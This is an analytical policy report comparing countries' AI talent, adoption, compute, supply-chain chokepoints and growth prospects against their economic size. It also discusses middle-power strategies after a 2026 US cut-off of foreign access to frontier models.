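Across the 21 countries in Zeki's data, which exclude China, the rank correlation between the number of AI researchers and GDP in 2025 is 0.78. The United States has 42 percent of these countries' researchers and about 43 percent of their GDP, so its share of talent is almost exactly what its economic size predicts, unlike its share of chips or investment.

GDP and the number of researchers overlap so much that they predict models about equally well. If the countries that Stanford HAI does not name had no notable models, the rank correlation of models with GDP is 0.45, and with researchers 0.42. Both are low mainly because 16 of the 21 countries tie at zero models, including large economies with many researchers, such as Germany and India. South Korea also lowers both, since it has many models for its GDP and even more for its number of researchers. Without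 it, the correlation would be 0.49 with GDP and 0.57 with researchers, a small difference in a sample of 20 countries. Zeki may undercount South Korean and Japanese researchers, particularly if its sources are mostly in English, which would make the number of researchers look like a worse predictor than it is.

The comparison with China gives more support to talent as an explanation. The United States has 1.7 times as many notable models as China, which is much closer to its lead in highly cited papers (1.1 times) or GDP (1.5 times) than to its lead in compute or investment. But the companies that build the models also produce some of the highly cited papers, and comparing only two countries can't separate the effect of talent from that of GDP. India and Germany each have about eight times as many researchers as South Korea in Zeki's data, and neither has a developer near the frontier. Researchers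 seem to need a company or government that will pay for very large training runs, and if they can't find one at home, many of them move.

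## How widely AI is used and what that may do to economic rankings

A country needs chips and researchers to build a leading AI model, but its people can use one over the internet without either. Using AI may also matter more than developing it for the economy as a whole, if Ding is right that spreading a technology counts for more than inventing it.

### Where people use AI

The most detailed estimates by country come from Microsoft, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. The late 2025 figures below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from two news reports on the next edition, one in Thai by อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and the other IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

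| | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1 to 1 |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 64.3% | 2 to 2 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 40.6% | 18 to 12 |
| United States | 28.3% | 33.0% | 24 to 21 |
| World | 16.3% | 18.8% | – |

Stanford HAI's AI Index gives the same figures for late 2025, so it does not independently confirm Microsoft's estimates. It also reports that AI use correlates strongly with GDP per head, although the UAE and Singapore are well above the trend. GeekWire puts the United States about 13 points below the trend, the largest shortfall of any wealthy country. With 13 more points, the United States would have ranked seventh instead of 24th.

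Income is also a poor guide to AI use in some other countries. IT-Online reports that South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies in early 2026, two places above Japan. Incomes in Japan are several times higher than in South Africa.

Language may be one reason. Microsoft notes that AI use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. In Japanese, the score on a standard knowledge test rose from about 50 percent for GPT-3.5 to 80 percent for GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. The timing doesn't prove that language caused the rise in use, because newer models also improved in other ways. But Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* reports that countries whose languages are poorly represented online use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access. AI use in some countries might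 therefore rise quickly as models improve in their languages, even if those countries don't become richer first.

Microsoft also describes a widening gap in AI use between the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio hardly changed, though. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start and 1.78 times as likely at the end, so use is growing at nearly the same percentage rate in both groups.

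Internet access accounts for much of the difference. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Among internet users, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in early 2026, a ratio of only 1.3. Microsoft sensibly uses internet access to calculate its estimates, but some of the correlation between use and income therefore comes from the method.

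### What one company's data miss

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted for the market shares of different devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the data only partly capture Apple devices and that Microsoft lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran.

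If Apple owners use AI more than Windows owners do, the estimate for the United States, where Apple is popular, will be too low. But Apple is also popular in Norway, which ranks third, so this probably doesn't explain the whole American shortfall. GeekWire suggests two other explanations, that American workers are pessimistic about AI's effect on their jobs and that American companies are slow to deploy it, but doesn't test either.

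Microsoft probably greatly underestimated AI use in China, which it put at 15.4 percent, or about 150 million people, in the first half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency, counted 515 million users of generative AI that June. Many of them use Chinese chatbots such as Doubao on their phones, and data from Windows computers would largely miss that use.

Survey estimates are higher in the United States too. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025, roughly twice Microsoft's estimate. If all 515 million Chinese users were of working age, China's rate would be 53 percent. Some are children or pensioners, so the true rate must be lower, but Chinese people may use AI almost as much as Americans do.

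Anthropic's data exclude China, where the company doesn't offer its Claude models. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1 percent of the working-age people and 3 percent of the use scores 3. Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The United States scored about 3.6, roughly sixth in the world, so its low rank in Microsoft's data may reflect how Microsoft measures use as much as how much Americans use AI. But Claude may also be more popular in its home market.

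Anthropic also found that a 1 percent higher GDP per head goes with a 0.7 percent higher score, which means that

Claude use per person ∝ (GDP per head)^0.7.

A country ten times as rich as another would therefore have about five times the use per person. Singapore's income per head is roughly 90 times Nigeria's at market exchange rates, so the formula predicts 23 times the use, which happens to match the ratio of their scores. Multiplying by population gives

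total Claude use ∝ GDP^0.7 × population^0.3.

If two countries have equal populations, Claude use is divided more evenly between them than GDP is. By contrast, the United States leads China by far more in compute than in GDP.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, uses Anthropic's own data to argue that income does not explain differences in AI adoption among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The worldwide correlation can still be strong because it depends partly on the very large differences between the richest and poorest countries, as it does in the cyber rankings.

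### Why the heaviest users are not the main builders

The table compares AI use in early 2026 with notable models in 2025. The number of users is the share of people using AI multiplied by the working-age population, so it has the same weaknesses as Microsoft's data.

| | Share using AI | Approximate users | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 6 million | – |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 3 million | – |
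| France | 47.8% | 20 million | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 18 million | 1 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 13 million | 5 |
| United States | 31.3% | 69 million | 50 |
| China | 16.4% | 160 million | 30 |

The ranking of these seven countries by share of people using AI is almost the reverse of their ranking by number of notable models. This pattern would be much weaker across the whole world, because most poor countries have low use and no notable models.

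Part of the reversal comes from comparing a rate with a total. China and the United States have by far the most users in the table, as well as the most models. Similarly, India scores low on Anthropic's index but ranks second to the United States in total Claude use, according to Anthropic (2026).

Building a model also costs far more than using one. A developer must pay for training before it has any users, and only a few countries have companies that can afford this. Users often pay nothing, though they need a phone or computer, an internet connection and a language the model handles well. Middle East AI News counts only seven countries with a model among the top 200, while Microsoft could measure use in 147 economies.

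Microsoft's measure also counts a student who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who has AI agents working all day, though the programmer may use thousands of times as much compute. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, the measure is closer to how soon a technology arrived than to how intensively people use it, and differences in intensity widened income gaps between countries in the twentieth century. The UAE's lead is good evidence that AI has reached most of its people, but much weaker evidence that its economy gains the most from AI.

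### Simulations of growth

Anthropic has warned that heavier and broader AI use in rich countries could widen global inequality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. That would depend on how much AI use adds to economic output.

The economist Daron Acemoglu sets out a simple way to estimate this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

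productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving.

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" assumes that within ten years AI will affect 4.6 percent of work in the American economy and cut the cost of that work by 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of 0.66 percent. The inputs came from studies of early chatbots. AI agents can now do much longer and more varied tasks, so the result is probably far too low, but the formula is still useful for comparing countries.

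Rich countries have more of the office work that AI can do. IMF economists estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. If every country used AI equally and saved the same amount per affected job, rich countries would still gain about 2.3 times as much per worker as poor ones.

In the IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) model a world economy in which a country's gains from AI depend on how much of its work AI can affect, how prepared it is, and whether it can get the technology and data. AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not eliminate it. The IMF's measure of preparedness closely tracks income, so the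 larger benefit to richer countries is partly an assumption of the model.

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* shows how much the projected income gains from AI depend on assumptions about whether poorer countries catch up in technology. If they continue to lag, AI raises incomes 14 percent by 2040 in high-income economies, 11 percent in middle-income ones and 8 percent in low-income ones. If they instead halve their gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, the gains are 14 percent in middle-income economies and 15 percent in low-income ones.

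An older IMF paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso and colleagues, 2020), is more pessimistic. It models AI as machines that can replace workers. Rich countries gain more from installing them because their wages are higher, so investment moves there from poor countries. Output in poor countries can then fall for a time. In a version where the machines replace only unskilled workers, it can fall permanently because those countries' exports lose value. The model would fit widespread automation better than a future in which AI mainly helps people do their existing jobs.

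### Would any country change place?

In the World Trade Organization's less equal scenario, AI puts a typical rich country about 6 percent further ahead of a typical poor one (1.14/1.08 = 1.056). That is too little to change the economic ranking of most countries. A difference of one percentage point in annual growth for other reasons would widen the gap between two economies by more than twice as much over fifteen years.

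Countries with economies of similar size could change places in the rankings more easily. *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), an OECD paper, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. The estimated gains are up to 50 percent smaller in some other G7 countries, partly because finance and information technology make up a smaller share of their economies.

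Suppose AI added 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's growth and half that to Japan's. After ten years, the difference would have raised Britain's GDP by about 7 percent relative to Japan's, enough to close most of the recent gap between them at market exchange rates. But the exchange rate between the yen and the pound can move by that much in one year.

The United States and China are further apart. China's GDP at market exchange rates would have to grow about 4.3 percentage points a year faster than America's to catch up in ten years. If AI added 1.3 points a year to American growth and half that to Chinese growth, the American economy would grow from 1.53 to 1.63 times the size of China's over that decade. The UAE produces about half a percent of world output, so it would still be a small economy even if AI raised its output by 10 percent.

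Some benefits would not appear in these rankings. Stanford HAI puts the value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, about half a percent of GDP. Much of this value comes from free tools, and GDP largely leaves out the value of free services.

Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, argues that a country's gains from AI depend not only on leading in advanced models but also on its labour market, its government's finances and whether people who lose jobs to AI can keep spending. The United States and China will therefore not necessarily gain the most, and she doubts that anyone can identify the winners with much confidence. The simulations above mostly give these problems little weight, and a country that replaced workers quickly but could not support them might gain less than one would expect from its rate of AI use.

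### Could cheap expertise help poor countries most?

AI might narrow income gaps between countries by providing some of the skills that poor countries lack because they are short of doctors, teachers and other skilled people. A chatbot that gives competent medical advice is worth more where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks, to local needs and languages instead of building frontier models.

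Some field evidence supports this:

- **Customer support, mostly in the Philippines.** Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 workers at an American software company. With an AI assistant, they resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced workers improved by about a third, while the best improved very little.
- **Clinics in Kenya.** OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi. Those with the assistant made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients felt afterwards.
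- **Schools in Nigeria.** A World Bank trial gave pupils six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher's guidance. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for so short a programme. Pupils in the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of additional teaching.

In a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of the owners an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Businesses that had been doing well earned about 15 percent more, but those that had been doing badly earned about 8 percent less, apparently because their owners asked for help with harder problems. AI advice may therefore help most where people already have the skill or money to act on it.

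The results from the Philippines also leave open whether AI will raise or lower the country's income. It can make support workers there more valuable to foreign companies, but a better model might answer customers without them, and the country would then lose export earnings.

None of these trials measured growth across a whole economy, and even with a large effect on growth, a poor country would take a long time to overtake a rich one. Kenya's income per head is about a fortieth of America's. If AI helped Kenya grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the United States, catching up would take about 185 years. At 5 points, it would take about 75. Kenya could overtake countries with similar incomes much sooner, unless they used the same tools equally well.

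## Countries that do better or worse than their economies predict

Several small economies lead the world on one measure of AI, while some of the largest hardly appear on others. The table shows the clearest cases, with each economy's share of world GDP in 2025 at market exchange rates.

| | Share of world GDP | Where it departs from expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.5% | First in the IMF's preparedness index, second in share of people using AI |
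| United Arab Emirates | 0.5% | First in share of people using AI |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.9% | Some of the largest planned data centres |
| Taiwan | 0.7% | Makes over 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Netherlands | 1.1% | Makes all the machines that print those chips |
| South Korea | 1.6% | Third in notable models, and makes most AI memory |
| Italy | 2.2% | No notable models listed for 2025, 27th of 30 in cyber power |
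| Japan | 3.7% | No notable models listed, 48th in share of people using AI |
| Germany | 4.3% | No notable models listed, despite nearly 50,000 AI researchers |

Chance alone would produce some outliers. If 190 countries had scores on five measures, and the gaps between actual and predicted scores were random and followed a bell curve, about 22 of the 950 scores would be more than two standard deviations above the prediction. A large gap therefore means little until someone can explain it. An advantage also means little for national power if a stronger state could easily take it away.

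### Singapore

Singapore's record is much less surprising given its income per head than given the size of its economy, which is about a fiftieth of America's. Income per head is about the same in the two countries at market exchange rates. Singapore's IMF score is 0.80 and America's is 0.77. Anthropic's formula linking Claude use to income predicts the same usage score for both countries, and Singapore's actual score is only a little over a quarter higher than America's.

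Some of that remaining gap may exist because Singapore is a city. Anthropic found in 2025 that people in Washington, DC used Claude almost four times as much as their share of the American population would suggest. It would be fairer to compare Singapore with another rich city, and it would not stand out next to Washington.

State capacity probably helps too, since the World Bank rates Singapore's government as the most effective in the world. Large employers there also seem to use AI for more than occasional chatbot queries. A Taiwan Embassy (2025) report on AI in Singapore says DBS, the country's largest bank, has 10,000 of its 40,000 employees in information technology and runs over 800 AI models. The models generated S$750 million in value in 2024, about 3 percent of the bank's income, though that figure is presumably DBS's own estimate.

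Singapore trains no frontier models and depends on foreign ones, but it is protected by dealing with both the United States and China. The Atlas Institute (2025) describes it as a neutral hub where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei, and doubts that other countries could copy the whole arrangement. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on American open-weight models and, since late 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. If the United States cut off access to its models, Singapore could switch to Chinese ones and would still have its engineers and competent agencies.

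Southeast Asian countries can balance between the United States and China only as long as neither makes them choose. Hass (2025) argues in *US-China AI Competition* that they should keep this balance because looking like one power's exclusive partner would be dangerous.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Income explains AI use less well in the UAE than in Singapore. France and the UAE have about the same GDP per head, but 70 percent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in early 2026, compared with 48 percent in France. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, many of them young and used to working in English, which probably raises AI use. The UAE figure could also be too high, because Microsoft's estimate starts from data on Windows computers, which many of the country's manual labourers don't have.

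The UAE's computing power is less unusual for its economy than its plans suggest. In November 2025 the American government authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company. If each chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, each company could import about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 percent of the current world total. That is slightly below the UAE's share of world GDP and about half of Saudi Arabia's. Microsoft has separate licences for its own Emirati data centres, and any later licences would raise these figures. But neither country will have much more computing power than its economy predicts until the giant campuses it has announced are running.

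Those campuses are plausible because both governments have plenty of capital and energy, and can approve projects quickly. Speed may matter most. In a financial model of AI data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that a one-year delay would cost an American site more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. The ability to provide land, power and permits quickly is therefore an advantage, and it is a form of state capacity.

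Saudi Arabia is a weaker case than the UAE. Its economy is nearly twice as large, and so far it stands out mainly for what it plans to build.

Neither country makes the chips it needs for AI. Liu and Turobov find that companies from many Gulf states supply only a few parts of the AI supply chain, often within one or two of its 14 layers. The American government can therefore stop the two countries' expansion by refusing export licences for chips, and it has already used this power. G42 removed Huawei's equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies to win American cooperation.

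Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with a superpower as one of four strategies for middle powers, meaning countries that have substantial resources but are not superpowers. Chatham House regards the UAE, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project, as having aligned itself "from a position of strength". The UAE did get a good bargain, but it wasn't negotiating as an equal, because it had to give up its other suppliers first.

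The UAE has also used its money to gain influence elsewhere. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a February 2026 agreement for G42 to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with Emirati capital and under Indian data rules. It would be among India's most powerful AI machines, but it would be equivalent to only about 8,000 H100s and would still depend on American chips.

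Gulf data centres are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The physical losses were small compared with the region's plans, but lenders and insurers may now charge more. On Lokshin's figures, an extra 2.5 percentage points a year in interest or insurance would cancel out the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers of computing.

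### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea matter because others can't easily do without what they make. How secure their position is depends partly on where the work takes place. Liu and Turobov therefore distinguish headquarters-linked positions, which a country has because a supplier is based there, from territorial positions, which it has because production happens there.

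In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of relatively simple chips with its headquarters in Nijmegen. The government's authority did not extend to the factory in China that packages most of Nexperia's chips, and China responded by blocking exports from that factory. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

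Taiwan hosts both TSMC's headquarters and the factories that make nearly all of the company's most advanced chips. According to the Taipei Times (2026) report on Stanford's AI Index, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but depends on TSMC for their best chips.

AI has also made Taiwan richer, which explains some of the correlation between AI and wealth in its case. Taiwan's GDP grew by more than 8 percent in 2025, mostly because of demand for AI hardware, and investors value its AI companies at more than twice its GDP.

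The United States wants to depend less on Taiwan for chips. In a trade agreement in January 2026, Taiwan promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in America. If production moves, the companies will still have their headquarters in Taiwan, but Taiwan will share the manufacturing with America. Moving production takes years, though. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there only in late 2024, using a process that was no longer its most advanced. A rival without TSMC's experience would need longer, so Taiwan's position is probably safe for several years unless there is a war.

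The Netherlands is only a mild outlier by export value. Atradius, a credit insurer, ranks it eleventh among exporters of AI-enabling goods, and its economy is about the eighteenth-largest in the world. It is important because ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. But ASML makes the light source for those machines in San Diego, and American rules cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, so the Dutch government would find it hard to let ASML sell the machines to China against American wishes.

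South Korea is easier to replace as a supplier than Taiwan or the Netherlands, but it does well on more measures. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but the American company Micron makes it too, so the United States has a partial substitute. South Korea is the only one of the three on Stanford HAI's list of countries with notable models in 2025.

South Korea's lead over countries of similar size seems to be growing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korea's science ministry, which counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, 59 American ones and 35 Chinese ones. These counts are higher than Stanford HAI's, probably because Epoch AI kept adding models to the underlying list. On the ministry's figures, South Korea produced about 2.2 times as many models relative to GDP as the United States. Epoch AI has also added four South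 Korean models from the first half of 2026. However, Brookings points out that the South Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

All three economies have high incomes and competent governments, and it's hard to imagine a poor or badly run state producing a company like ASML. But Denmark and Norway are at least as rich and well governed as the Netherlands, and neither has anything similar. Income and state capacity may be necessary for such a position, but they don't predict which country will get it.

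### Japan, Germany and Italy

Japan and Germany look like failures if one counts models and like leaders if one counts exports. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* uses trade in 103 AI-enabling goods, such as chips, chip-making equipment and the materials for both. It first calculates

specialisation = (good's share of the country's exports)/(good's share of world exports).

If a good makes up 2 percent of Japan's exports and 1 percent of the world's, the ratio is 2. A country counts as specialised in any good with a ratio above 1. The index adds up the complexity scores of those goods. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the highest generally go to goods that only a few diversified economies export. The sum equals the number of goods multiplied by their average complexity.

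| | Specialised goods, 2023 | Average complexity | Sum | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.69 | 44 | – |
| China | 66 | 0.62 | 41 | 30 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.65 | 40 | – |
| United States | 53 | 0.66 | 35 | 50 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.67 | 35 | – |
| South Korea | 40 | 0.69 | 28 | 5 |
| Italy | 35 | 0.63 | 22 | – |

The first five rows are the top five of 162 economies, and the last two are comparators. Japan ranks above China because its goods are more complex on average, but this is unusual. Across all 162 economies, the sum has a correlation of 0.997 with the number of goods, so the index mostly measures breadth. A monopoly also adds nothing extra to the score. The trade category that includes ASML's machines counts once, as it would for a country with ten competitors.

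The goods also have uses outside AI. They made up 12 percent of world exports in 2023, and some countries re-export goods they did not make. The index is therefore good evidence that Japan and Germany have the industrial skills behind AI hardware, but not that they make much money from AI.

Some Japanese and German products are as hard to replace as TSMC's. Laranjeira (2026) reports in *Nem EUA nem China* that one Japanese company supplies more than 95 percent of a material essential for advanced chips. This is probably Ajinomoto's insulating film. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so part of the Netherlands' apparent power belongs to Germany. Liu and Turobov find that Japanese companies contribute to many layers of the AI supply chain but supply few elements in each, which gives Japan many sources of influence, most of them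 small.

Germany and Japan's lack of notable models in 2025 puts them well behind the United States and China relative to GDP, but hardly behind other countries. If countries produced models in proportion to GDP, Germany and Japan would each have had about four of that year's 95. But the United States and China had 80 of them, and Stanford HAI names only nine from other countries. Germany has about 7.5 percent of the GDP outside the two leaders, so its proportional share of those nine would be 0.7. If each model were an independent draw, a country with that share would have none about half the time.

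In 2024, Germany's best-known developer of language models, Aleph Alpha, stopped trying to compete with the largest models. European governments have not filled the gap. According to Brookings, the EU announced a 20-billion-euro goal for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, then opened a tender in July 2026 with up to 10 billion euros of public money and a target of at least 20 billion from private investors. Brookings blames fragmentation, since member states compete over who will host the computers and whose company will lead. Fragmentation is probably a better explanation for Europe's lack of a hyperscaler than for Germany's record, because France is also in the EU and has Mistral.

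Japan's low rate of AI use is a clearer shortfall, because a country doesn't need its own frontier developer to use chatbots. Models' poor Japanese also explains less of the shortfall than it used to.

Japan is focusing on robots instead. Noetra, a project with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for machines in factories, hospitals and transport. China is a strong competitor, with about 2 million industrial robots in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan. But Japan has roughly two and a half times as many per person. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so it will depend on American permission. Even if each chip had the computing power of ten H100s, the cluster would equal only 1.4 percent of today's world AI compute. Noetra expects to have its robotics model around fiscal year 2030.

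The case for calling Italy an underperformer is weaker. It has the eighth-largest economy and ranked 27th of 30 in the Belfer Center's cyber index, but that index measures intentions as well as ability. Italy specialises in a respectable number of AI-enabling goods. It ranks second to China in potential, a measure of how closely the AI-enabling goods a country does not yet specialise in relate to what it already exports. In earlier data, economies with more potential later raised the share of AI-enabling goods in their exports, but the study found no statistically significant effect on the number of these goods they specialised in. Italy's potential is therefore only a weak reason to expect a broader range of AI exports.

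### When access to the best models stopped

Using AI built abroad is attractive only if the supply is reliable, and in 2026 it was not. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Chatham House, those with access by early June were twelve partners (mainly American technology companies and banks), more than forty other organisations, American agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute. The EU had been offered access. Most other governments could not use the model to check their own systems, although attackers might soon have something similar.

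Anthropic then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the American government ordered the company to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official confirming that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

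The order cited national security but gave no details. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It says the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view, and the government has not published its evidence. The government later lifted both the order and its restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

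The order made no exception for allies. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese users lost access along with everyone else, even though American AI relies on machines, chips and materials from their countries. There is no public evidence that this reliance hastened the reversal.

The cut-off also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. That may better explain why it didn't last. Once companies can verify nationality, a future order could exclude foreigners with much less harm to Americans, so the end of this cut-off should not reassure other countries much.

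How much a country loses in such a cut-off depends on the alternatives. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and open-weight Chinese models were only months behind on everyday tasks, so a tax office could have kept working with little trouble. A cyber agency would have lost far more, since even Kimi K3, released the following month, scored less than half as high as the top American models at hacking.

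### Which future a middle power should prepare for

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios based on two uncertainties. The best models may improve quickly or slowly, and the "frontier premium", the gap between them and open-weight or other cheap alternatives, may be large or small.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies push to restrict the most powerful models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the events of June as an early version of this. The other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Where the gap is small, nearly every country can get a good model, and the countries that use it well gain the advantage.

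Leicht and Ball (2026) think in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Singapore and the UAE have already shown that small states can do this. But the strategy works much better when the frontier premium (the advantage of the best models over the alternatives) is small. When it is large, a country that has reorganised its hospitals around a foreign model has more to lose if it is cut off, because any replacement would be much worse. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, attributes second-tier states' access to advanced AI mainly to open models catching up with the frontier within months, and warns that this may not continue.

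Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint in nearly every scenario, especially the most dangerous ones. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but thinks countries should not use their positions to pressure others, because that would invite a confrontation.

Past disputes give some support to both. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea. South Korean companies responded by finding or developing other sources for some of them, which reduced Japan's leverage, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. China, by contrast, got what it wanted from the Netherlands over Nexperia within weeks. A threat seems to work best when the target cannot replace the product quickly and the supplier can bear the retaliation. With ASML, the Netherlands meets only the first condition, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

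Middle powers also have influence because the United States needs partners. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that it needs a coalition because no Western market can match China's combination of a protected home market and vast production capacity. This gives the United States a reason to treat allies well in general, but does little to guarantee them access to a particular model at any given time.

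Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share large training runs, computing centres and other things that need scale, while each controlled its own applications. These countries would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the software than about its price.

Money is the main difficulty. Brookings thinks even this limited effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public funds amount to tens of billions. It therefore suggests using existing government spending. EU public bodies buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, so committing 1 percent would give suppliers 20 billion euros a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Trade rules limit how far governments can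 favour their own suppliers, although they allow exceptions for security.

A more ambitious plan is to build frontier models jointly. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of the combined GDP of the G7 countries without the United States, so they could afford it. But five American companies expect to invest more than five times that amount, over $700 billion, in 2026 alone.

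The United States might object to either plan and apply pressure through conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, tariffs or its military alliances. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, joining Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The letter was probably aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether the department sent it, but its wording could also cover a project by America's own allies.

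### Do the exceptions refute the rule?

These countries refute the strictest version of the claim, that every country's AI capability is proportional to the size of its economy. Singapore and the UAE rank highly mostly for readiness and use, which follow income per head much more closely than total GDP. Income and competent government account for nearly all of Singapore's lead and perhaps half of the UAE's.

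Taiwan and the Netherlands are more serious exceptions. All advanced AI depends on them, which their GDP, income and state capacity would not have predicted. But their power is narrow, because each controls one stage of production, relies on other countries for the rest, and has produced no frontier model. Only the United States and China, the two largest economies, hold positions across nearly the whole supply chain.

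Alliances with the United States explain only part of the remaining differences. The chip suppliers are all American partners, and the Gulf states rose with American licences, but Germany, Italy and Japan are allies too, and alliance has not given them leading models. An explanation used only when others fail also can't be proved wrong. Alliances are better understood as a condition that a small state must meet to buy the best chips and sell to the largest market. They help explain why the UAE can plan a giant data centre and Iran can't, but not why South Korea has more notable models than Germany.
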